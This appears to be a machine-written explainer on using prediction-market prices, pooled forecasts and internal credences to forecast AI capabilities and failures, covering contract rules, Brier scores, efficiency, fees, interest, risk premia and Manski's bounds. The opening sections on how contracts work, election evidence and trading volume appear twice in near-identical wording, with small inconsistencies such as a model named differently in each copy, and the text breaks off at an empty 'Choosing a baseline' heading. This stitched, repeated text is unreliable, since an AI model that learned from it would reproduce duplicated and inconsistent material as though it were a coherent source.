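# Prediction Markets and Internal Credences as Forecasts of AI Capabilities and Failures

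## Prices, pooled forecasts and internal credences

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as a team winning, a bill passing, or one company's AI model outranking another's. A contract's price serves as a rough probability of the event. For questions about AI, forecasting sites also provide probabilities by pooling people's credences (the probabilities they assign to claims) without any trading. Staff inside AI companies hold credences about models that the public has not seen, and an AI system can output a probability that it will succeed at a task. These probabilities can all concern the same event, and they often differ.

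### How a contract works

The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, whose main international site the commission does not regulate. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains that the standard contract on both pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents therefore stands for a 40% chance. When someone buys "Yes" at 40 cents, someone else in effect buys "No" for 60. On the contract's date, the exchange resolves it by applying the written rules, checking the source they name and paying the winners.

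On Kalshi, traders bet on which company's model will have the highest coding average on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a public set of tests for AI models whose operators periodically rewrite the questions so that models cannot simply memorise the answers. In late August, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, the nearest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 83.94, and bids for the Anthropic contract were near 60 cents.

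The prospect of profit ties that price to a probability. Suppose a Yes contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance. By her estimate, the $1 payout is worth 60 cents on average, so she expects to gain 10 cents per contract. With $100 she can buy 200 contracts, which she thinks gives her a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100, for an expected gain of $20. More generally, a trader with credence q facing a price p expects to make q − p on each Yes contract, or p − q on each No contract.

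Her buying also moves the price. She buys from everyone willing to sell at 50 cents, then at 51 and 52, and her expected profit per contract shrinks until it reaches zero at 60. Traders with lower credences sell to her as the price rises. Where the price stops depends on both the traders' credences and how much money they bet. Fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and people's dislike of risk also keep the price from being a clean probability. If the true chance is 40%, she loses an average of 10 cents on each contract she bought at 50, and over many bets money moves from people with bad credences to people with better ones.

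Some evidence from elections supports this account. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that every market-based forecaster beat every poll-based model in the national race, even though the traders were very unlike the voting population. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts did worse. They ran for only six days with little volume, which left traders little reason to correct a bad price.

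Higher trading volume does not always go with more accurate prices, though. The magazine Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to early March 2026. It was written by the head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has a commercial interest in markets looking weak. Among contracts that ran for 90 days or more, higher volume went with better accuracy. Among shorter ones, he found no statistically significant relationship, possibly because entertaining topics attract uninformed traders or because a few people supply most of the money. Many contracts on AI models run for a week or a month, so I would not take heavy trading in them as a sign of an accurate price.

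## Prices, pooled forecasts and internal credences

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as whether a bill passes or whether one company's AI model outranks another's. A contract's price serves as a rough probability of the event. For questions about AI, forecasting sites also provide probabilities by pooling people's credences (the probabilities they assign to claims) without any trading. Staff at AI companies hold credences about models the public has not seen, and an AI system can output a probability that it will succeed at a task. These probabilities can all concern the same event, and they often differ.

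### How a contract works

The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, whose main international site the commission does not regulate. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains that the standard contract on both pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents therefore implies a 40% chance. For every buyer of "Yes" at 40 cents, someone else in effect buys "No" for 60 cents. When the date arrives, the exchange resolves the contract by applying the written rules, checking the source they name and paying the winners.

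On Kalshi, traders bet on which company's model will have the highest coding average on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a public set of tests for AI models, and its operators rewrite the questions from time to time so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that in late August Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94, and bids for the Anthropic contract were near 60 cents.

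The pursuit of profit ties that price to a probability. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks the event has a 60% chance. She values the contract at 60 cents, so she expects to gain 10 cents on each one. With $100 she can buy 200 contracts. By her estimate, she then has a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100, an expected gain of $20. More generally, a trader with credence q who faces a price p expects to gain q − p on each Yes contract, or p − q on each No contract.

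Her buying also raises the price. She buys from traders with lower credences, first at 50 cents, then at 51 and 52, and her expected profit on each new contract shrinks until it reaches zero at 60. Where the price stops depends on what traders believe and how much money they bet. Fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and people's dislike of risk also keep it from being a clean probability. If the true chance is 40%, she loses an average of 10 cents on each contract she bought at 50, and over many bets money moves from people with bad credences to people with better ones.

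Elections provide some evidence for this account. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares exchange prices with poll-based forecasting models. Every market-based forecaster beat every model in the national presidential race, even though the traders were very different from the voting population. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts did worse. They ran for only six days with little volume, which left traders little reason to correct a bad price.

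Higher trading volume does not always mean a more accurate price, though. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), the head of FutureSearch analyzed Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to early March 2026. His company sells AI forecasting and so competes with the exchanges. Among contracts that ran for 90 days or more, those with higher volume tended to be more accurate. Among shorter ones he found no statistically significant relationship, possibly because entertaining topics attract uninformed traders, or because a few people supply most of the money. Many contracts on AI models run for a week or a month, so heavy trading in them is weak evidence of an accurate price.

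### What people bet on

AI accounts for a small share of trading on prediction markets. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket exchanged $53 billion in July 2026 and $47 billion in August, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), and most of the summer's trading was on sports. The Asterisk analysis found about $25 million in total on questions about which lab would have the top model on a given date. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, put trading across AI markets at around $20 million for August 2025 alone. These two figures are hard to reconcile, probably because Raab counted a wider set of questions.

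The newest figure is for contracts on Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which had drawn tens of millions of dollars by 28 October 2026, $6 million of it on the timing, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Even if the total were $50 million and all of it had been traded in August, it would have been about 0.1% of that month's trading. Volume also falls quickly from one question to the next. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows $319,365 across all its valuation brackets.

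Questions about the models themselves mostly concern rank and release dates. Polymarket's "best AI model" contracts resolve based on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) quoted Anthropic at 76 cents in late September to hold first place at the end of the year. The head of FutureSearch considers such contracts of little use to decision-makers, since votes are not objective test scores and Kalshi's weekly versions cover too short a period. The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a single week. It also reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing, in the following year, that it had developed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system as smart as a person). That contract depends on an announcement, which OpenAI controls, rather than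 on whether AGI has been developed.

A few contracts concern how companies behave. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price of one. None of the contracts above pays out because an AI system failed. The pause contract comes closest, but it depends on a decision by managers.

Research on price accuracy has a similar gap. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines Kalshi and Polymarket prices by subject, but 42.5% of its Polymarket markets fall under "Other", which combines technology launches with celebrity events and meme bets. It is largely an assumption that findings about politics or sport also apply to AI.

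### Pooled forecasts

A pooled forecast can substitute for a market price where there is little or no trading. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks its members for probabilities and dates, such as when the first general AI system will arrive. It publishes the median forecast and scores members' forecasts afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%. The median is 20% and the mean is 31%. The median would stay at 20% if the last person moved from 90% to 31%, whereas in a market that person could move the price a long way with a large enough bet.

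Pooled forecasts and market prices can differ widely, as they did on the LiveBench question. 商傳媒 describes a panel of eight experts whose median forecast gave Anthropic 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, while Anthropic's contract traded near 60 cents. The panel also gave 9.5% to a win by a company with no contract on Kalshi, which would make every existing Yes contract expire worthless. Anyone who trusted the panel could have bought No on Anthropic for about 40 cents and valued it at 65 cents. Traders with money either did not know of the panel's forecast or did not believe it.

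A forecasting pool lacks the financial pressure of a market. Members lose no money by posting a careless number and leaving it there for months, and a member who is sure that the median is wrong cannot profit from saying so. Scores and reputation partly make up for this.

In return, a pool needs no fees or counterparties and ties up no capital. The last advantage matters most for distant events. The Information found that traders on Manifold, a play-money exchange, considered AGI equally likely to come before or after 2036. A real-money contract at 50 cents would hold the buyer's stake for about a decade. In a bank at 4% interest, the 50 cents would grow to 74 cents, more than the 60 cents that a trader with a credence of 60% would expect from the contract. She does better to stay out, so the price never reflects her information.

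It is still unclear whether betting real money improves forecasts of AI. The Asterisk analysis could not compare the exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold because too few of their questions overlapped.

### Credences from the inside

Seven of the eight LiveBench panellists said the event most likely to upset the ranking was the release of a Codex-branded GPT-5.6 model (Codex is OpenAI's coding line) before the end of the year. The panel was guessing about that release, but the people at OpenAI who plan releases presumably had a much sharper credence about it, and so about the contract. Similarly, the Google team that had trouble bringing Gemini 3.5 Pro up to internal performance targets knew about the problem before any trader did.

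Companies can collect such credences. Google has experimented with internal prediction markets since 2005, and the head of FutureSearch built Google's current one in 2020. But companies seldom publish these numbers, and the forecasts that do become public tend to be imprecise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that he expects an AI able to learn as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Nobody can score that forecast until he attaches a probability to the range. Staff who speak in public may also have reasons to sound more hopeful, or more worried, than they are.

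An AI system's own estimate is the easiest forecast to collect. Before a coding agent starts work, its user can ask for the probability that the finished code will pass a set of tests. If the agent outputs 0.8, the user can compare that estimate with the test results within the hour. AI systems now also forecast outside events well, but skill at forecasting wars or song charts does not establish that a system can forecast its own mistakes. Two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and machines, in early September, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

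### Calibration and the Brier score

All these numbers are probabilities, so we can judge them by the same measures. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The example below compares two forecasters on four invented questions.

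| Question | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model tops the coding leaderboard this month | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A lab releases its next model this quarter | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| An agent finishes a week-long project unaided | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A company withdraws a model after a failure | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
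| Brier score | | | 0.05 | | 0.25 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, since half of his 50% events happened, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Ana's score is far better because she gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not. Four questions are too few to tell whether she is calibrated. Even with 100 forecasts at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically see anywhere from about 61 to 79 of the events happen, by luck alone.

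The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone whose true credence is 60% expects a score of 0.24 if she states 60%, and a worse score of 0.33 if she states 90%. In a pool, this gives forecasters some of the incentive to be honest that profit gives traders in a market. However, scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly. A forecaster who says 1% about events that happen one time in a hundred scores about 0.01 without knowing anything specific about each event.

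### Three forms of efficiency

Besides accuracy, a test can examine whether a forecast used the available information, a property economists call efficiency. Let o be the outcome (0 or 1), f the forecast and I some body of information. The forecast is efficient with respect to I if E[o − f | I] = 0, meaning that, given I, the forecast is neither too high nor too low on average. In a 1970 review of research on stock prices, Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of efficiency according to what I contains.

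Weak-form efficiency means that past price changes do not predict later ones. On 27 September, Humphries listed Google at 8 cents to hold the top Arena place at the end of October. By 13 October, 吳 (2026) reported 70% in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. Weak-form efficiency allows a jump like that, but it rules out patterns afterwards, such as prices tending to keep climbing or to fall back. For a pooled forecast or a company's internal credence, the equivalent claim is that past revisions do not predict the next one.

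**Semi-strong form.** If a market is semi-strong efficient, traders can't beat its price by using public information such as leaderboard scores, release notes, news reports and published expert forecasts. Kalshi would fail this test if panels like the one on LiveBench regularly made more accurate forecasts. The Straits Times mentions an entrepreneur who used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is weak evidence of inefficiency, because newspapers mostly hear from winners and one account doesn't show how many other traders lost money. The same test applies to forecasts outside markets. A Metaculus median is not semi-strong efficient if anyone could improve on it by checking Polymarket.

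Under the **strong form** of market efficiency, prices also reflect private information, so even an employee who knows the launch date could not profit. This is hard to believe for AI contracts. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, according to Asterisk, and The Information describes companies scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential knowledge. An internal credence meets the strong form if it reflects the information in the organisation's own records. An AI system that gives itself an 80% chance of success on a kind of task would fail this test if its logged success rate on such tasks were 50%.

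### Wrong is not the same as inefficient

If Google did finish October in first place, the 8-cent price had a squared gap of 0.85, about as bad as a forecast gets. That alone would not make it inefficient. Among many contracts at 8 cents, about eight in a hundred ought to pay, and each of those eight will look foolish afterwards. A charge of inefficiency needs something that people could have known on 27 September and that, across many such contracts, predicts the direction of the error. (Any such test also leans on a model of what the price should have been, the joint-hypothesis problem.)

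A market's Brier score doesn't show whether traders could have profited from its prices. Suppose 99 of 100 contracts priced at 90 cents pay out. The Brier score is 0.018, which is very good, but if public information was enough to identify such contracts in advance, a buyer could have made about 10% before fees. If 100 contracts are instead priced at 50 cents on events as unpredictable as a coin toss, the Brier score is 0.25, yet no trader could have expected a profit.

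## Writing a contract and reading a probability from its price

Testing whether a price was wrong requires first identifying the event it refers to. A few lines of rules determine who gets paid on what traders call a bet on the "best AI model". Even when the event is clear, trading costs, interest, differences in the value of money across outcomes, and disagreement among traders can each make the price differ from the event's probability. The size of each effect can be estimated.

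### The rules of a "best AI model" contract

Polymarket offered contracts on which company would own the top model on 31 October 2025 on Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes. According to Struct, a site that copies Polymarket's rules and trades, the exchange checks the leaderboard's text section at noon Eastern time that day, with a setting called "style control" switched off. A Yes contract pays $1 if its company owns the model with the highest Arena score. If two models tie, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI.

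Each of these details narrows the event. A model that takes first place at 1 p.m. is too late. Being better at coding or mathematics doesn't help a model unless voters prefer its answers. Ties are broken alphabetically, which gives Anthropic a small advantage over Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contract is also on the company rather than a particular model. Polymarket has offered contracts on single models, such as whether claude-opus-4-6-thinking would be the best on 13 June 2026. A buyer of that contract would have lost if a newer Anthropic model had taken first place.

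Style control is a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of people's tendency to vote for long, neatly formatted answers. Struct also copies a second group of Polymarket contracts for the same day. These had the same check time and tie rule but used the leaderboard with style control on, which is the default. Invented scores show how the two groups could settle differently.

| Invented Arena scores at noon | Style control off | Style control on |
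|---|---|---|
| Google's best model | 1,462 | 1,448 |
| Anthropic's best model | 1,455 | 1,451 |
| Company whose Yes contract pays | Google | Anthropic |

Someone who had bought Google under both sets of rules would win one bet and lose the other, so a gap between the two prices isn't evidence that traders made a mistake. A researcher who collects prices by title alone could easily mix the two series and attribute the resulting inconsistency to the market.

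Polymarket later changed the wording. Its rules for 31 December 2026, which appear in Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, order models by Arena rank, then by unrounded score, then alphabetically. Suppose Google's model scores 1,459.8 and xAI's 1,460.3, both hold the top rank, and the leaderboard displays 1,460 for each. Under the new rules, the exchange would pay holders of xAI contracts. The 2025 rules did not mention decimals, so an exchange that used the displayed scores would have broken the tie alphabetically and paid holders of Google contracts.

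Rules also have to cover cases where the source is unavailable. If the leaderboard is down at noon, the "best AI model" contracts stay open until it returns. If it never returns, Polymarket settles them from another source, which the rules do not name. By contrast, according to Struct's *Next xAI Model*, a contract on the debut of xAI's next model resolves to No if the leaderboard stays unavailable through the seventh day after the release. Yes holders would then lose their stake however good the model was.

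### When the yardstick changes before settlement

A leaderboard or benchmark can also still exist on the settlement date but measure something different. AI benchmarks don't last long, and two prominent ones changed in the first half of 2026.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it to measure coding ability. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) describes the audit behind that decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A contract that paid if any model reached, for example, 90% would have depended partly on which correct solutions the faulty tests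 accepted. If the contract relied on the score OpenAI announces for each new model, it might have had no score to settle on.

The other change was a correction to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published a corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part, in June after dealing with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. A model that had solved 28 of the original 50 would have scored 56%. If it had failed all seven of the missing problems, it would score 65% on the new set, and a contract on passing 60% would go from losing to winning without any change in the model.

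Traders who see this coming will include it in the price. Let c be the chance that the yardstick changes before settlement, a the chance of Yes if it stays the same, and b the chance of Yes if it changes. The price, before the other corrections, is then

p = (1 − c) × a + c × b.

Suppose a contract has a 0.40 probability of resolving Yes if the benchmark is not revised and 0.70 if it is, and the probability of a revision is 0.20. The price is then 0.46. If the benchmark's operators announce a revision, the price rises to 0.70, although nobody has learned anything about AI. A researcher who read that jump as a change of opinion about AI progress would be wrong.

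A contract writer can reduce this risk by naming a version of the benchmark and specifying which score counts if the operators withdraw it. But traders may then be betting on a test everyone knows is faulty. Kalshi's LiveBench contract for the end of 2026 carries a milder form of the risk, because LiveBench's questions also change.

### Fees and the gap between buying and selling

An exchange can display several numbers as "the price" of a contract. One is the price of the last trade, which may be days old if few people are trading. Another is the midpoint, the average of the highest bid (the most that anyone offers to pay) and the lowest ask (the least that anyone will accept). In Polymarket's example, a bid of 40 cents and an ask of 60 cents give a midpoint of 50 cents. That midpoint is a poor guide to any trader's credence, because neither a trader who thinks the chance is 42% nor one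 who thinks it is 58% would accept either offer.

Fees widen this range. A trader who accepts an existing offer is a taker, and one who posts an offer and waits is a maker. On Polymarket, takers pay a fee of

C × rate × p × (1 − p),

where C is the number of contracts and p the price, and makers pay nothing. The rate for the "Tech" category is 0.05. It was 0.04 under the rules that Polymarket replaced on 20 November 2026, so a study that covers both periods needs both rates.

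Suppose the bid is 28 cents and the ask is 32. Buying Yes costs 32 cents plus a fee of 1.1 cents, so it makes sense only for someone with a credence above 33.1%. Buying No costs 72 cents plus a fee of 1.0 cent, so it makes sense only for someone whose credence in Yes is below 27.0%. Everyone in between does nothing, so a 30-cent midpoint here means a probability somewhere from 27% to 33%. A trader can avoid the fee by posting her own bid for Yes at 29 cents and waiting, but other people are most likely to accept it just after news that makes Yes less likely, when 29 cents is too high.

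*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) adds fees to a model in which the price equals the true probability when trading is free. With a flat fee of 1 cent per contract, anyone whose credence is within a cent of the price stays out. These people have the most accurate beliefs, but the price barely changes without them because the remaining traders' errors in both directions roughly cancel out. The exception is very cheap contracts, whose prices fall about 15% below the true probability, to 1.7 cents for an event with a 2% chance. Under the formula Kalshi used in 2023, which had the same form as Polymarket's with a rate of 0.07, the shortfall is only about 3%.

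Fees affect traders' returns more than they affect prices. On Polymarket, 100 contracts at 10 cents cost $10 and carry a 45-cent fee, or 4.5% of the stake. At 90 cents they cost $90 with the same fee, or 0.5%. Buyers of cheap contracts therefore lose a larger share of their money to fees even when the price is right, which can look like favourite–longshot bias (the pattern in which cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply).

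### Money tied up until settlement

Traders give up the interest they could earn on money tied up in a contract until it settles. This loss hardly matters for a contract that settles next month, but it can move the price of a two-year contract by several cents, and it would keep traders out of a decade-long AGI contract.

Suppose everybody believes an event has a 95% chance, the contract has two years to run, and money in the bank earns 4% a year. A dollar in the bank grows to 1.04² = $1.0816. Yes is worth 95 cents on average in two years, which is worth 0.95 / 1.0816 = 87.8 cents today, so nobody buys Yes for more than that. No is worth 5 cents in two years and 4.6 cents today, so nobody buys No for more than 4.6 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price of 95.4 cents. At any price from 0.878 to 0.954, no one gains by opening a position. With credence q and growth factor G (here 1.0816), the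 no-trade range runs from

q / G to 1 − (1 − q) / G.

Its width is 1 − 1/G, or 7.5 cents, whatever q is. A buyer of Yes and a buyer of No together put up $1 and get $1 back in two years, which is worth 92.5 cents now. Between them they lose 7.5 cents, so both can expect to gain only if their credences differ by more than G − 1, which here is 8.2 percentage points.

People who already hold opposite positions are in the reverse situation. At 90 cents, a Yes holder and a No holder would both benefit from selling, because closing the pair releases the dollar now rather than at resolution. Traders therefore tend to leave long-dated contracts on which they agree, and the last price can be anywhere in the range.

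The shared belief is usually off-center in that range, and at 95% it is almost at the top. If everyone thinks an event has a 5% chance, the range runs from 4.6 to 12.2 cents, so a two-year contract on an unlikely AI breakthrough can be priced at 12 cents even though no one thinks the chance is above 5%. Over one month, the range is only about a third of a cent wide.

Interest on stakes narrows the range, so the range depends on which exchange the price comes from. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, though only to eligible US users with an average monthly balance of at least $250, and it can change the rate at any time. If a trader gives up 4% elsewhere and receives 3.5% on a position whose price stays roughly constant, the range in the example narrows to about 0.940 to 0.951. Polymarket was paying 4% in March 2026, but only on thirteen named events, all about elections,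 national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so a long-dated AI contract there had the full 7.5-cent range.

### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome

So far a dollar has had the same value whether the event happens or not. That is a reasonable assumption for a leaderboard. It is less reasonable for events that would make many traders richer or poorer, since money matters more to people who have less of it. Finance handles this with the formula

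price = E[M × payoff],

where E means the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and M is the value of a dollar in each outcome divided by its average value. Interest is left aside here.

If an event has probability 0.30 and a dollar is worth 0.8 times as much to traders when it happens as when it doesn't, the average value of a dollar is 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.94. In the outcome where the contract pays, M is 0.8 / 0.94 = 0.851, so the price is 0.30 × 0.851 = 0.255. The price is 4.5 cents below the 30 cents that the probability implies. This gap is the risk premium, which arises because the contract pays when a dollar is worth less to traders.

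To recover the probability from the price, we convert the price to odds, divide by the relative value of a dollar, and convert the result back to a probability. A price of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. Dividing by a relative value of 0.8 gives odds of 0.536, which is a probability of 0.349.

The adjustment for an AI contract depends on how much richer or poorer the event would make traders. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, so a relative value of 0.8 means that traders would be 25% richer if the event happened. A breakthrough that raised technology shares might make people who own many of them that much richer, and the price of a contract on it would be too low. If the same breakthrough put traders out of work, they would want the contract as insurance and the price would be too high. With a dollar worth 1.25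 times as much to them if the event happened, a contract on the 30% event would trade at 34.9 cents.

Nobody observes this relative value directly, so a tester has to assume a range for it. If the range is 0.8 to 1.25, a price of 30 cents is consistent with probabilities from 25.5% to 34.9%. For contracts on which company tops Arena at the end of a month, the adjustment is probably close to zero. An OpenAI employee who owns shares in the company might buy Anthropic contracts as insurance, but many traders have no such stake and will sell to her at a price close to the probability.

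### What the price reveals about traders' beliefs

Even with no fees, no interest and no risk premium, a price need not equal the average credence of the people trading. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed how far apart the two can be when traders have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs and care only about expected profit. Such a trader puts her whole budget on Yes if her credence is above the price and on No if it is below, however large or small the difference.

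Suppose 100 such traders have $1 each and the price is 30 cents. If 30 of them have credences above 30%, they spend $30 on Yes and get 100 contracts. The other 70 spend $70 on No at 70 cents per contract and also get 100, so the market balances. If 40 traders had credences above 30%, demand for Yes would exceed demand for No and the price would rise. In general, the price settles where it equals the share of traders whose credence is above it.

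That condition fixes how many traders are on each side and reveals very little about how strongly they hold their views.

- For the lowest possible average, the 30 buyers of Yes have credences just above 30% and the 70 buyers of No are certain that the event will not happen. The average is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.
- For the highest, the 30 are certain that it will happen and the 70 have credences just below 30%. The average is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51.

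For a price p, Manski's bounds on the average credence are p² and 2p − p², so a price of 30 cents fits any average credence between 9% and 51%. If budgets depend on beliefs, the same condition holds for dollars instead of people, and one rich trader counts as much as many poor ones.

Traders may also learn from the price. Manski found that this doesn't change the price as long as nobody's credence crosses it. If everyone in the example moved their credence halfway towards 30%, the price would still be 30 cents, but the average credence would have to be between 19.5% and 40.5%.

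Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had analysed the worst case. Real people seldom bet everything they have on a small advantage. If traders have logarithmic utility, someone with wealth y and credence q buys

y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, with a negative number meaning that she bets on No. With $100, a credence of 40% and a price of 30 cents, she buys about 48 contracts for $14.29, whereas Manski's trader would spend the whole $100. Because the size of the bet grows in proportion to the gap between credence and price, the bets balance exactly when the price equals the average credence, weighted by wealth. In Manski's low case, where 30 traders believe just over 30% and 70 are certain of No, traders with logarithmic utility would bring the price down to about 9 cents.

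Logarithmic utility is a convenient assumption, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried others. With credences spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average credence. The gap was larger for traders who did not mind risk, and it grew as credences became more spread out. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out which spreads of credences could produce both figures. Across all their assumptions, the average credence was between 54.2% and 58.6%, with Manski's traders giving some of the highest values. This is an easy case because the price was near 50 cents, where the model's errors are smallest. The calculation also treats the public's beliefs as if they were the traders'.

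Better evidence comes from a free contest in which people stated a probability for every American professional football game over four seasons, with about 1,320 contestants per game. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped the roughly 40% of contestants who often answered 0 or 1, and compared the others' probabilities with market prices. The average credence was close to the price. Where they differed, the price was further from 50 cents than the average credence was, as would happen if traders were more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies.

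I think the reply succeeds for most contracts on AI models, because their prices are often in the middle of the range and their traders are looking at the same leaderboard. It is weaker for rare events. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn about prices near $0 or $1 and about widely spread beliefs, and opinions on the more dramatic AI questions vary widely. Suppose 95 of 100 traders think some AI disaster has a 0.1% chance and five think it has a 50% chance. With Manski's traders the price is 5 cents, while the average credence is 2.6%. The gap is only 2.4 cents, but anyone who used the price to plan for the disaster would be using a probability almost twice the traders' average.

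Manski's bounds can also rule out explanations. For the Anthropic LiveBench contract, priced at about 60 cents, they put traders' average credence between 36% and 84%. The expert panel's median was 35.0%, so disagreement among traders is not quite enough to reconcile the price with an average credence as low as the panel's, even under the assumptions most favourable to that explanation.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on an economics blog, objected that proponents of prediction markets had never claimed that the price equals the average belief, only that it predicts the event well. It added that Manski had offered no other way of combining traders' information that predicts better. Someone who checks prices against outcomes can accept this and ignore the bounds, but the bounds still matter to someone who writes that "traders think there is a 30%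 chance."

### Contracts on catastrophe

The risk premium becomes extreme when the event would reduce the value of money. The table applies the formula to an event with a 30% chance in every case.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens (1 if it does not) | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | 0.255 |
| 0.1 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 0 |

In a bad recession, which belongs in the top row, people are poorer but shops and banks still work, so an extra dollar is worth more than usual and the price is above the probability. For human extinction, in the bottom row, M is zero in the only outcome where the contract pays, so the price is zero at any probability below 1.

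Suppose a Yes contract on human extinction within two years costs 20 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 50%. A winning Yes contract would be worth nothing to her, because neither she nor the exchange would still exist. If she instead buys No for 80 cents, she receives $1 in every future in which she can use it. She therefore does better to buy No, even though she thinks extinction is more likely than the price implies, and the same is true of every other trader, whatever their credence.

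Interest stops the price of a contract on human extinction from falling to zero. Buying No at 95 cents earns 5 cents over two years, which is less than a bank would pay at 4% a year. At that rate, nobody gains by selling Yes below about 7.5 cents, and nobody gains by buying it at any price above zero, because no one would be alive to collect. A price of 3 cents is therefore compatible with any credence in extinction, and a rise from 3 cents to 6 gives no reason to think traders have become more worried.

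Between these extremes, a disaster might leave money useful but threaten the exchange, the bank that holds the stakes or the source named in the rules. Each threat lowers the expected payoff and pushes the price further below the probability. A contract writer can choose an event that leaves all three working, such as a government order to stop a training run, but settlement rules are often hard to write even for AI failures on that scale.

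Pooled forecasts avoid part of the problem, because members can state a credence without giving up any money. But the problem returns when the forecasts are scored. A member who puts extinction at 0% will get a perfect Brier score on that question in every future where someone is left to calculate it, so the score gives her no reason to report a higher number, even if she believes the risk is higher.

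## Scoring forecasts of AI capabilities

A researcher can score a stated probability as soon as the question settles, without the corrections that a market price needs. The fullest scored record of AI forecasts is from a survey in which 421 people, around the start of 2025, forecast benchmark results, company revenue and risk ratings for the end of that year. Scoring such a record means fixing the date of the forecasts, choosing a baseline, applying a scoring rule and checking whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

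### Fixing the date

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 24% (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

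The forecast was nearly perfect because two errors happened to cancel when the organisers pooled everyone's answers. According to Epoch AI, the median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median among those who answered after it was about 10 points too high.

The date of a forecast also affects who looks skilled. The AI Futures Project, which helped to write the survey, gives its own staff's results in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, finished 41st of 413 ranked forecasters, but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3. The second ranking is fairer, since most of the 413 had seen o3's results when they answered and he had not.

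### Choosing a baseline

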